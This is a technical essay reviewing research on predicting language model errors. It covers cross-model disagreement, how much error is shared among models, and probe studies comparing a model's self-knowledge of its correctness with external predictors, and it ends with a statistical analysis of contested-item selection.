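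Wording may be part of the problem, since perplexity can penalise an unusual phrasing of a right answer, as Gorbett and Jana note. When Qwen was used to check OLMo on the same task, cross-model perplexity also fell below chance, with an AUC of 0.47, though Qwen was 13 points more accurate. Disagreement between the two models' answers still predicted OLMo's errors with an AUC of 0.85, so Qwen did not share most of OLMo's gaps in knowledge.

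The same two models gave a very different result on MMLU. OLMo's own entropy predicted its errors no better than chance (0.50), while perplexity under Qwen reached 0.90. This is awkward for the claim that models disagree where they are uncertain. If Qwen disagreed with OLMo mainly on questions where OLMo was close to a decision boundary, OLMo's entropy should have been higher on those questions and so should have predicted its errors too. (OLMo is an extreme case, though. Mistral's entropy had an AUC of 0.72 on the same benchmark.)

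### Disagreement with answers a model keeps repeating

One can also estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times. This fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) adds answers from other models to catch such errors.

Their method uses a similarity score $s$ between two answers, calculated from numerical representations of the texts. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two answers from the model under test and $q$ an answer from another model. They define

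$$\text{AU} = 1-\operatorname{avg}\,s(r,r'), \qquad \text{TU} = 1-\operatorname{avg}\,s(r,q), \qquad \text{EU} = \text{TU}-\text{AU}.$$

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) here means the model's inconsistency with itself. Total uncertainty (TU) is the average difference between its answers and those of the other models. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is TU minus AU.

The table gives some examples, with an invented similarity of 0.2 between "Sydney" and "Canberra" and 1 between identical answers.

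| M's answers | Other models' answers | AU | TU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always Sydney | always Canberra | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| half Sydney, half Canberra | half Sydney, half Canberra | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| always Sydney | always Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows resemble the confident split and the near-tie in the entropy decomposition. In the last row every model repeats the same error, and all three measures are zero.

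Hamidieh and colleagues justify EU by assuming that the average of the models' answer distributions equals the true distribution. This assumption is false when the models share an error. The method can still be useful without the assumption, since TU is a graded measure of disagreement with other models.

The study tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on ten tasks, with 100 prompts from each. Both methods used ten answers, to keep the comparison fair. AU took all ten from the model under test, and TU took two from each of the five models. A larger Llama model marked the answers by comparing them with reference answers.

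To study confident errors, Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the tasks and took the 5% of answers with the lowest self-inconsistency, which would be about 250 of 5,000. Among these, EU was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference shrank as self-inconsistency rose. It appeared for all five models and, on average, within individual tasks, so it doesn't come only from mixing easy tasks with hard ones.

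A model that gives the same answer every time is unlikely to be near a decision boundary. Yet other models contradicted some of these consistent answers, and did so more often when the answers were wrong. Some contested items are therefore confident splits, but the comparison does not show what share.

On TriviaQA, taking 20 answers from the same model instead of 5 raised the mean AUC of self-inconsistency from 0.74 to 0.77, still below the 0.89 that TU reached with five answers, one from each model. The size of TU's advantage is uncertain because the table reporting these results gives it a mean of 0.87 with ten answers, while the main results for TriviaQA give 0.82.

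These are the main results for six of the ten tasks, averaged over the five models.

| Task | AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions on scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

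TU had a higher mean AUC than AU on all ten tasks. The largest gains were on HotpotQA, CoQA and translation from German to English. But the models were right on 93% to 97% of the CoQA prompts, so each CoQA AUC depends on only three to seven wrong answers. The translation AUCs also depend on very few wrong answers. The HotpotQA result is better evidence because each model made roughly 30 to 40 errors.

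The method added little on GSM8K, QASPER and TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that models may differ without being wrong when a right answer can be phrased in many ways. On GSM8K, the weak result probably comes from the similarity score, which compared whole worked solutions. Gorbett and Jana compared only the final answers and got an AUC of 0.90, though with stronger verifiers. The AUC was still 0.82 when Llama checked Mistral, which it led by only seven points.

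Disagreement with less able models can also mislead. On GSM8K, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, and using TU instead of AU lowered its AUC from 0.73 to 0.63. But on TriviaQA, models of 7 to 9 billion parameters improved error detection for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a single model less than half Mistral's size did the same for Mistral. These tests partly fill a gap in Gorbett and Jana's work, which included no weaker verifiers.

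Hamidieh and colleagues found that EU worked better on datasets where the models' correct answers overlapped more. They measured overlap between two models by taking the questions that at least one got right and finding the share that both got right. For M and N this is four out of eight, or 0.5. Across the datasets, overlap had a correlation of 0.72 with the AUC of EU. When models get different questions right, they will often disagree with each other's correct answers, as happens to M on Turkey and Morocco. Disagreement is a better sign of error when models get the same questions right and give different answers when they are wrong.

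They also tried replacing the other companies' models with copies of the tested model with random noise in their weights. This sometimes helped, but less overall than using the other companies' models. These copies differ from retrained ones, but they too may keep many of the original's errors.

### How much do language models share their errors?

Both methods depend on other models not repeating the error. Kim and colleagues also analysed which pairs of models most often chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, their regression on the Helm data predicts the same wrong answer in 60% of such cases, which is also the average over all pairs. The figure rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average and falls to 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Coming from the same company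 adds only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the HuggingFace leaderboard.

So choosing models from different companies only slightly reduces the overlap in their errors, and better models share more of their errors. But the errors that accurate models still make may differ from those of weaker models. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth, and that better models may be more likely to choose them. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to share errors, since two models could both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

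Accurate models also agree more often simply because they are both right more often. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). Let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that two models give to option $o$ of a multiple-choice question. Their observed agreement is the chance of a match if each picks an option at random according to its probabilities:

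$$c_{\text{obs}} = \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{questions}}\ \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities they give to the right option. Independent models that spread the rest evenly over $k-1$ wrong options would agree at the rate

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}.$$

The measure is then

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

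which is 0 for independent models and positive for models that agree more than their accuracy would predict. It has the same form as error consistency, but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

For example, suppose each model gives its chosen option a probability of 1 on questions with four options. Two models that are right 90% of the time would agree on 81.3% of questions by chance. If they agree on 90%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.46. Two models that are right half the time would agree on 33.3% by chance, so they need to agree on only 64% for the same $\kappa_p$.

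The correction assumes that all questions are equally hard. Suppose each model is right on 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and their errors are independent within each group. Then $\kappa_p$ is 0.17, even though the models' errors are related only through question difficulty. Because $\kappa_p$ uses probabilities, it can also be 0 for two identical models, if they give each option 0.5 on every two-option question.

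Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

They also show that shared errors can mislead when one model marks another's work. In one comparison, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41% on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Across nine judges, a model's marks correlated with its similarity to the judge, even after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found a related bias on Helm. If one model's answers serve as the answer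 key, less accurate models score too high because the key contains some of their mistakes.

Newer studies find the same pattern in stronger models. In the comparison of judges described earlier, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were wrong on the same items about six times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different providers.

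Even a correlation of 0.21 has a large effect on a panel. The appendix to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that the factor in Tumer and Ghosh's formula for averaging classifiers also applies to the variance of the share of models that are right. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 therefore provide as much information as $10/2.89$, or about 3.5, independent ones, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Even an unlimited number of such judges would provide less information than five independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, ignoring the correlation made one system look significantly better than another when it was not.

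*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a much higher correlation, averaging 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions, and describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise". This may overstate how alike they are. If the error is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, every surprising outcome gives all forecasters a similar error. For example, if two forecasters predict coin tosses and each says 0.5 plus their own random mistake of about 0.2, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, even though the mistakes are independent.

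Popular wrong answers raise a similar problem on multiple-choice tests, because two models may choose the same wrong option just because most models do. Tieman and Markou allow for this by calculating how often other models that get the question wrong choose the same answer as each other. They combine this with the pair's own error rates to predict how often the pair should share a wrong answer, and compare the prediction with the observed rate.

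Some disagreements may have nothing to do with knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, reasoned that if models disagree because some lack a piece of knowledge, each model should tend to get the questions that require it right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the strongest such pattern after accounting for overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. It came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and removing the letter preference left only a marginal excess of correlation between questions. Missing knowledge may still matter, since each question might depend on a different fact. But Gorbett and Jana used a version of Llama-3.2-1B as a generator, so some of the MMLU errors that their verifiers detected may have come from a preference for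 certain letters.

### What agreement and disagreement are worth

How well agreement predicts correctness depends mainly on how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions, and on 20% exactly one of them is right. Then both are right on 60% and both are wrong on 20%. The table shows how useful it is to compare their answers, depending on how often they give the same answer when both are wrong.

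| Identical joint errors | A model's accuracy when the two agree | Its accuracy when they disagree | AUC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 26% | 0.90 |
| 60% | 83% | 36% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 77% | 45% | 0.63 |

The 10% row might describe arithmetic, where wrong answers vary widely. Its AUC happens to match the average for GSM8K, although the verifiers there were more accurate than the generators. The 60% row uses the Helm average. As more errors coincide, agreement and disagreement both become weaker evidence of whether an answer is right.

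Agreement can be very useful when models tend to make different errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) has several models answer a problem and selects the most common answer. This can outperform process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The paper identifies low correlation between the models' errors as the decisive condition.

Disagreement remains a useful warning even when models tend to make the same errors. The best model in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* was wrong on 9.5% of the questions, but all 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6%. On at least 83% of the best model's errors, some other model had the right answer. But on many questions that the best model gets right, at least one of the 14 others will also disagree with it, and the majority answer does not reliably show which disagreements signal an error.

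Suppose two models give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. They then disagree only on items where exactly one of them is right. If the models are equally accurate, each is right on half of these items, so disagreement alone doesn't show which to believe. If one model is more accurate, it is right on more than half of them, and trusting it beats guessing. Any two equally accurate models are right equally often on the items where they disagree, even if they sometimes give different wrong answers, so disagreement alone still doesn't show which to believe.

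## Probe experiments: predicting a model's correctness from its own states and from another model's

When two equally accurate models, M and N, disagree, their answers alone don't show which one to believe, but their internal states might. If M has firmly recalled the name Ankara while N is close to guessing, a probe on M's activations could detect this before either model writes anything. It is harder to determine whether the probe needs M's activations or would work just as well on N's.

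### An early test with two models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. For each question in TriviaQA, they sampled 30 answers from the model and used the fraction that were right as the training target. If 20 were right, the target was two thirds. They added a small output layer for the prediction and trained the whole network along with it, whereas a probe leaves the network unchanged.

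A model with 52 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.86 on new TriviaQA questions. Without further training, its predictions carried over well to simple arithmetic (0.93), but much less well to GSM8K word problems (0.62) and guessing the last word of a passage (0.61).

Kadavath and colleagues saw that a high AUC need not mean self-knowledge, because the model might only have learned which questions are hard in general. So they compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. On the TriviaQA test set, only A was right on 650 questions and only B was right on 826. These questions form a disagreement subset, which is the kind of subset Ashuach and colleagues used four years later. The table shows the average P(IK) that each model gave to these questions.

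| Model that was right | Mean prediction by A | Mean prediction by B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

If both models' predictions reflected only shared difficulty, both would be higher for the same group of questions. Instead, each model's average was about 0.06 higher for the questions it got right. All four averages are a little below one half, which is what one would expect if contested items lie near a decision boundary. (A mixture of very high and very low predictions could give the same averages.)

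But these averages don't show that A's states contain anything special about A. Each model had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers, so A might have learned that it does well on, say, sport and badly on opera. Model B could have learned this about A from the same record.

Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained each model on both records. For predicting A's correctness, the AUC was 0.863 whichever model they started from. For predicting B's correctness, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. They report similar results on the contested questions alone. So only B predicted its own correctness better than the other model did, and its advantage was small.

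### How much the question gives away

A probe can predict correctness well by detecting the type of question. Researchers measure this by comparing probes with classifiers that have no access to the model.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest possible probes. Let $\mu_{\text{true}}$ be a model's average activations at the end of the questions it goes on to answer correctly, and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ the average for those it gets wrong. The probe scores a new question with activations $h$ by

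$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac12(\mu_{\text{true}}+\mu_{\text{false}}).$$

Suppose there are only two activations, with averages of (2, 1) for right answers and (0, 1) for wrong ones. A question with activations (1.5, 3) then scores 0.5. The second activation doesn't affect the score, because it has the same average in both groups.

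They trained this probe on TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other datasets. For comparison, they trained an "assessor" to predict each model's correctness from an OpenAI embedding of the question's text, without access to that model's activations. The table gives AUCs averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Assessor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 |
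| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On TriviaQA, which both were trained on, the assessor did better for five of the six models, so the question's text was enough to match the probe there. The probe generalized much better to new kinds of factual question, although not in every case. On Olympic medals, the assessor beat it for one Qwen model, by 0.622 to 0.586, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues state that the probe remained the strongest method there. Neither method was much better than guessing on GSM8K.

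Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about the model's own abilities that the text doesn't. The assessor's failure to generalize is consistent with that, but it is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that a language model's activations indicate how well known a person or city is. Another language model's activations might indicate this equally well, but they compared the probe with text embeddings, not with a second language model's activations. The assessor also used a different kind of classifier (logistic regression), which may account for part of the gap.

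Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to work out how much of a probe's score comes from the question. They describe three shortcuts that a probe can exploit:

- Subject areas differ in difficulty for a model. If it is weak in history, a probe can predict failure on every history question.
- Question formats differ too. A guess between two options is right half the time, whereas a guess at an open question is almost always wrong.
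- Answer keys can be incomplete. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn to expect failure on questions of this kind.

To estimate the total effect, Seo and colleagues used sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, to predict the correctness of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They assumed that sBERT can encode a question's subject and format but contains too little factual knowledge to share Llama's particular strengths. They then subtracted sBERT's AUC from the AUC of a probe on Llama's own activations. They repeated the test on refined datasets, removing questions with two options or testing on subject areas absent from training.

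| Dataset | sBERT | Llama's own states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, refined in both ways | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new subject areas | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

(For Mintaka, the paper prints a difference of 0.085, which doesn't match its own AUCs.)

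A probe's AUC of 0.89 on ParaRel is less impressive when sBERT, a tiny encoder with no access to the model's activations, gets 0.83. The remaining difference is an imperfect measure of self-knowledge. sBERT may be too small to recognise features of a question that a larger model could, such as the fame of the person it mentions, so the difference would include some signal that another model could also get from the question. Subtracting one AUC from the other also treats them as additive, which they are not, since a useless signal scores 0.5 instead of 0.

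Seo and colleagues also found a useful model-specific signal without the probe. They told Llama to answer each question in one word and recorded the highest probability it gave to any first token of the answer. On ParaRel questions from new subject areas, this probability alone predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.73, slightly better than the probe's 0.70, even though the probe used thousands of activations. The probability is closely related to the model's margin, so a probe of the model's own states may need only to recover the margin to beat a classifier that uses only the question.

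### Wrong answers that resemble right ones

Other errors may be hard to detect from a model's states. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separated errors by whether the model drew on something it had learned about the subject. A model may name Portland as the birthplace of someone who hardly appears in its training text, without having learned any link between the two. It may also name Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because its training text often mentions them together. The same association would give the right answer to some other questions about him.

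They told these cases apart by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt and measuring how much the model's probabilities for the answer changed. An error counted as "associated" if the change was larger than the average change for right answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%) were associated.

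A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt separated right answers from unassociated errors with an AUC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUC of only 0.69. When the probability of the model's answer was used instead, the AUC was 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49, no better than chance, for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

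Part of this contrast follows from how they sorted the errors. They classed errors as unassociated when the answer depended only weakly on the subject, so a probe that detects this dependence will separate those errors from most right answers. Still, the associated errors were hard to detect, and they made up a larger share of the errors on well-known subjects than on less well-known ones. In the most popular third of subjects, measured by Wikipedia views, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated ones.

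The boundary explanation fits associated errors poorly, because the model concentrates its probability on a few answers when it makes them. Like the consistent wrong answers that Hamidieh and colleagues studied, these errors can be confident. If M and N learned the same false association from similar text, they would agree on the wrong answer, so the item would not be contested. If only M learned it, the models might disagree, but M's states would closely resemble those it has when recalling a true fact. Cheang and colleagues' result suggests that a self-probe would do poorly in either case.

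### When another model predicts better

None of these 2025 experiments directly compared a language model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They fine-tuned both Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether Qwen's and Llama's answers to MMLU questions were right.

When the predictors were shown the models' answers, Qwen predicted the correctness of both models better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scored 83.5% on MMLU and Llama scored 78.3%. A predictor that can produce the right answer can compare it with the one it is shown. Qwen is therefore acting as a verifier, like those of Gorbett and Jana, and would have an advantage over Llama even if Llama's states did contain private information.

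Xiao and colleagues therefore repeated the test without showing the answers. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen reached 78.2% on the same task. The researchers take this as evidence that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness.

These two figures are weak evidence for that. Llama answered about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "right" would also be accurate about 78% of the time. Two predictors that had learned nothing about individual questions could have produced the same result. AUC would be more informative, because a predictor that gives every question the same score gets only 0.5.

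Their next experiment gives better support for a shared signal. They trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on records of eight models' successes and failures, and compared it with copies trained on one model's record each. The combined version predicted the correctness of Llama3.1-8B with an AUC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for the copy trained only on Llama3.1-8B's record. For Gemma3-27B, the figures were 0.865 and 0.811. Other models' records therefore helped to predict each model's correctness. But these predictors could see the answers, so some of what they learned may have been how to check an answer rather than how to predict a particular model's behaviour.

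### Separating self-knowledge from agreement

Ashuach and colleagues argue that such tests can hide self-knowledge. Because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, even a model-specific signal in N's states helps predict M's correctness. So an external probe can match a self-probe even when M's states contain information that N's don't.

Their three main models are Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each serves as the target, and separate probes predict its correctness from its own activations, those of each of the other two models, and those of an embedding model of similar size. The researchers define the "premium gap" as the self-probe's AUC minus that of the best external probe.

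Three of the five datasets, TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA, test factual knowledge. HotpotQA normally supplies documents that contain the answers, but here the models had to answer from memory. The other two datasets, GSM1K and MATH, test mathematics, and MATH has the harder problems. Depending on the pair of models, exactly one of the two was right on 1,592 to 1,802 of 10,000 HotpotQA questions and on 2,519 to 2,967 of 10,000 MATH questions.

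The probes used the activations for the question's last token, at every fifth layer and the final one. Ashuach and colleagues trained linear probes and also small neural networks with one hidden layer of 100 units (MLP probes), in case a linear probe missed part of the signal. For the main results, they averaged each probe's AUC over the layers.

The researchers did not retrain the probes on the disagreement subset, because the way they had chosen those questions could have let external probes score well without detecting anything about M itself. A probe on N's activations could detect whether N will succeed and predict the opposite for M. In the table of capitals, for example, N succeeds on Kazakhstan and Nigeria and fails on Turkey and Morocco, so M must fail on the first two and succeed on the other two.

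### Results on all questions and on contested ones

On the full sets of questions, self-probes had no reliable advantage. Only Gemma's self-probe was clearly ahead, by 0.017 to 0.021 on the three factual datasets. But Gemma's activations were usually also the best external source for predicting the other models' correctness. They may have been more informative about questions in general, or they may have contained private information about Gemma that also helped predict the other models' correctness, because those models were right or wrong together with Gemma on most questions. Both explanations fit the results on the full sets.

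The self-probes did better on the disagreement subset. With only the three main models and the embedding model as sources, they beat the best external probe in all nine factual comparisons, and every difference was statistically significant. This held for both linear and MLP probes.

Ashuach and colleagues then added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, both as a target and as another source of external probes. The next table shows the premium gap on contested items in this harder version of the test, averaged over layers.

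| Target | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Mintaka | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.023 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

All eight gaps on TriviaQA and HotpotQA are statistically significant, but only Llama's gap is significant on Mintaka. Mintaka is the smallest of the factual datasets, with 4,000 questions, so a gap of the same size is less likely to reach significance there. However, Qwen-3-32B showed no gap on Mintaka.

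(The significance tests compare the probes across ten rounds of cross-validation. Any two rounds share most of their training questions, so the ten differences are not independent, and the tests probably overstate how certain the gaps are.)

The paper's introduction puts the factual advantage at "~5%". This doesn't mean that the AUC rose by 0.05. It is the share of the distance between the external probe's AUC and a perfect score of 1 that the self-probe closed:

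$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{self}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{external}}}{1-\text{AUC}_{\text{external}}}.$$

If the external probe has an AUC of 0.50 and the self-probe has an AUC of 0.525, the self-probe has closed 5% of the gap to a perfect AUC of 1, but it ranks only 2.5 more pairs correctly out of every 100.

The paper gives both the gap and the share closed, so the AUCs can be calculated. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance between the external probe's AUC and a perfect 1, so that distance was about 0.50. The external probe therefore had an AUC of about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. For the factual gaps in the table, the same calculation gives self-probes an AUC of roughly 0.49 to 0.57, compared with about 0.7 to 0.8 on the full sets. So on contested questions the self-probes were better than the external ones, but not much better than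 guessing. Ashuach and colleagues attribute the drop in AUC from the full sets to greater uncertainty near decision boundaries.

Averaging over layers includes early ones that may contain little information about correctness. When Ashuach and colleagues compared the probes at their best layers, the gaps for the three main models rose to between 0.030 and 0.081 on contested factual questions. The self-probes' AUCs were still only about 0.53 to 0.59. For Qwen-3-32B, the gap was 0.045 on HotpotQA, 0.012 on TriviaQA and 0.005 on Mintaka. The paper's text describes the larger model's TriviaQA advantage as significant in both analyses, but the results mark it as significant only in the layer average.

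### Why mathematics may differ

In mathematics, the self-probes had no consistent advantage even on contested items. On MATH, the gap between self-probes and external probes stayed near zero at every layer. On GSM1K, external probes did better at most layers. At the best layers, they were ahead by 0.145 for Gemma, 0.090 for Llama and 0.096 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

The GSM1K figures are much less certain than the factual ones. The disagreement subsets have only 142 to 216 problems, and an AUC calculated from 180 problems has a standard error of about 0.04. Comparing the self-probe with the best of several external probes also puts the self-probe at a disadvantage, because one external probe may come out ahead by luck, especially when the sample is small. These results give no sign of a self-advantage on GSM1K, but they can't establish how large the external probes' lead is.

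Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a mathematics problem depends on the problem's structure, which is available to every model, whereas success on a factual question depends on what the particular model has stored. For example, by the end of a question asking for the capital of Kazakhstan, a model may already have retrieved the name Astana or failed to.

The timing of the measurement is another possible explanation. The models wrote at most 32 tokens to answer a factual question, but up to 2,048 to work through a mathematics problem. Whether M makes a mistake in the fifth step may depend on what it wrote in the first four, and the probe reads M's activations at the end of the question, before M has written any of them. The results therefore show no evidence of self-knowledge before the model starts working, but a probe applied later could still find model-specific information.

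### Where the factual advantage comes from

On contested factual questions, the gap was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive from about layers 10 to 15 (a quarter to two fifths of the way from the first probed layer to the last), and grew in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues connect this with fact retrieval. In Cheang and colleagues' experiments, too, information about the subject reached the end of the prompt in the middle layers, where the activations of right answers and unassociated errors began to diverge.

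Retrieval could produce a model-specific signal without giving the model any further knowledge of whether it is right. Once M has retrieved some evidence for Ankara and some for Istanbul, its later activations are likely to reflect its margin, which is how close the choice is. In Seo and colleagues' one-word test, a model's own answer probabilities predicted correctness about as well as a probe did. Ashuach and colleagues compare self-probes with external probes and embeddings, but not with the target's own answer probabilities, so their results don't show whether a self-probe detects anything beyond the margin.

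They also tested how much a probe can learn from the things a question mentions. They reduced each question to its names and nouns and listed these in a sentence beginning "This text discusses". For a question about the capital of Kazakhstan, the sentence would mention little more than "the capital" and "Kazakhstan". They gave this sentence to the target model and trained probes on the resulting activations to predict whether the model had answered the original question correctly.

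The table shows how much of the original probes' AUC above 0.5 these reduced versions recovered, averaged over the three main models.

| Dataset | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 75.0% |
| HotpotQA | 73.5% |
| Mintaka | 53.7% |
| MATH | 75.6% |
| GSM1K | none (AUC about 0.49) |

If a probe had an AUC of 0.76 on the original TriviaQA questions, recovering 75% would mean an AUC of about 0.70 from the names and nouns. On MATH, words such as "eigenvalue" probably indicate the topic and so the likely difficulty, but on GSM1K, a mention of a savings account indicates almost nothing about how hard the calculation is.

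Much of what the probes detect in factual questions therefore seems to be the model's familiarity with the people, places and things mentioned. Kazakhstan's capital, for example, may be obscure to most language models, in which case a probe on any of them would detect the difficulty, or it may be obscure to M because of gaps in M's training text. The test can't separate these cases because it used only the target's activations. Running the reduced questions through external models too, and scoring both kinds of probe on the disagreement subset, would show whether familiarity accounts for the self-probe's advantage.

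## Statistical analysis: what selecting contested items does to the scores

Ashuach and colleagues' probes had AUCs of about 0.5 on contested factual questions, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on the full sets. They attribute the low AUCs to uncertainty near decision boundaries. But researchers choose the disagreement subset by looking at which answers were right, and that choice alone can produce a drop of this size, even if every question is familiar and the models are no less certain about the contested questions than about the rest.

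The examples below use invented numbers, and the derivations do not come from a published paper, although the Rasch model is standard.

### A test with 1,000 questions

Suppose two equally able models, M and N, answer 1,000 questions at three levels of difficulty. Their errors are independent within each level.

| Questions | Number | Chance that each model is right | Both right | Only M right | Only N right | Both wrong |
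|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 95% | 361 | 19 | 19 | 1 |
| Medium | 200 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hard | 400 | 10% | 4 | 36 | 36 | 324 |
| Total | 1,000 | 52% | 415 | 105 | 105 | 375 |

Exactly one of the two models is right on 210 of the 1,000 questions. They are both right or both wrong on the other 790 (79%), which is close to the figure of about 80% that Ashuach and colleagues report for factual questions.

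Suppose a probe detects the difficulty of every question perfectly and detects nothing else. M has 520 right answers and 480 wrong ones, which makes 249,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer is on the easier question in 210,800 pairs, and the two questions are equally difficult in another 32,000, each of which counts as half. The probe's AUC for M is therefore 226,800/249,600, or 0.91.

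On the 210 contested questions, M is right on 19 easy, 50 medium and 36 hard ones, and wrong on the same number of each. Selecting only these questions therefore means that difficulty can't predict whether M is right, and the same probe has an AUC of 0.50. Its AUC is 0.985 on the other 790 questions, where the models are right or wrong together.

This doesn't depend on the three levels or on the probe being perfect. Let $x$ stand for everything about a question that affects both models, and let $p_M(x)$ and $p_N(x)$ be their chances of being right on questions of that kind. Subtracting the chance that both are right from each of these gives

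$$P(\text{only M right}\mid x) - P(\text{only N right}\mid x) = p_M(x) - p_N(x).$$

If the models are equally accurate on every kind of question, the difference is zero, and each model is right on half of the contested questions of every kind. Any score calculated from $x$ then has an AUC of 0.5 on these questions, apart from chance variation. A noisier probe with an AUC of 0.75 on all questions would also fall to 0.5. This result holds even if the models' errors are correlated, since correlation changes only the number of contested questions.

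A drop to 0.5 is therefore not evidence that contested questions lie near a decision boundary. Only 100 of the 210 contested questions in the example are medium ones, on which each model has an even chance. The other 110 come from groups in which each model is right 95% of the time or wrong 90% of the time. (These are rates for whole groups. When M gets an easy question wrong, it may have been nearly undecided or confidently mistaken, and the AUCs are the same either way.)

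### Choosing questions by their outcomes

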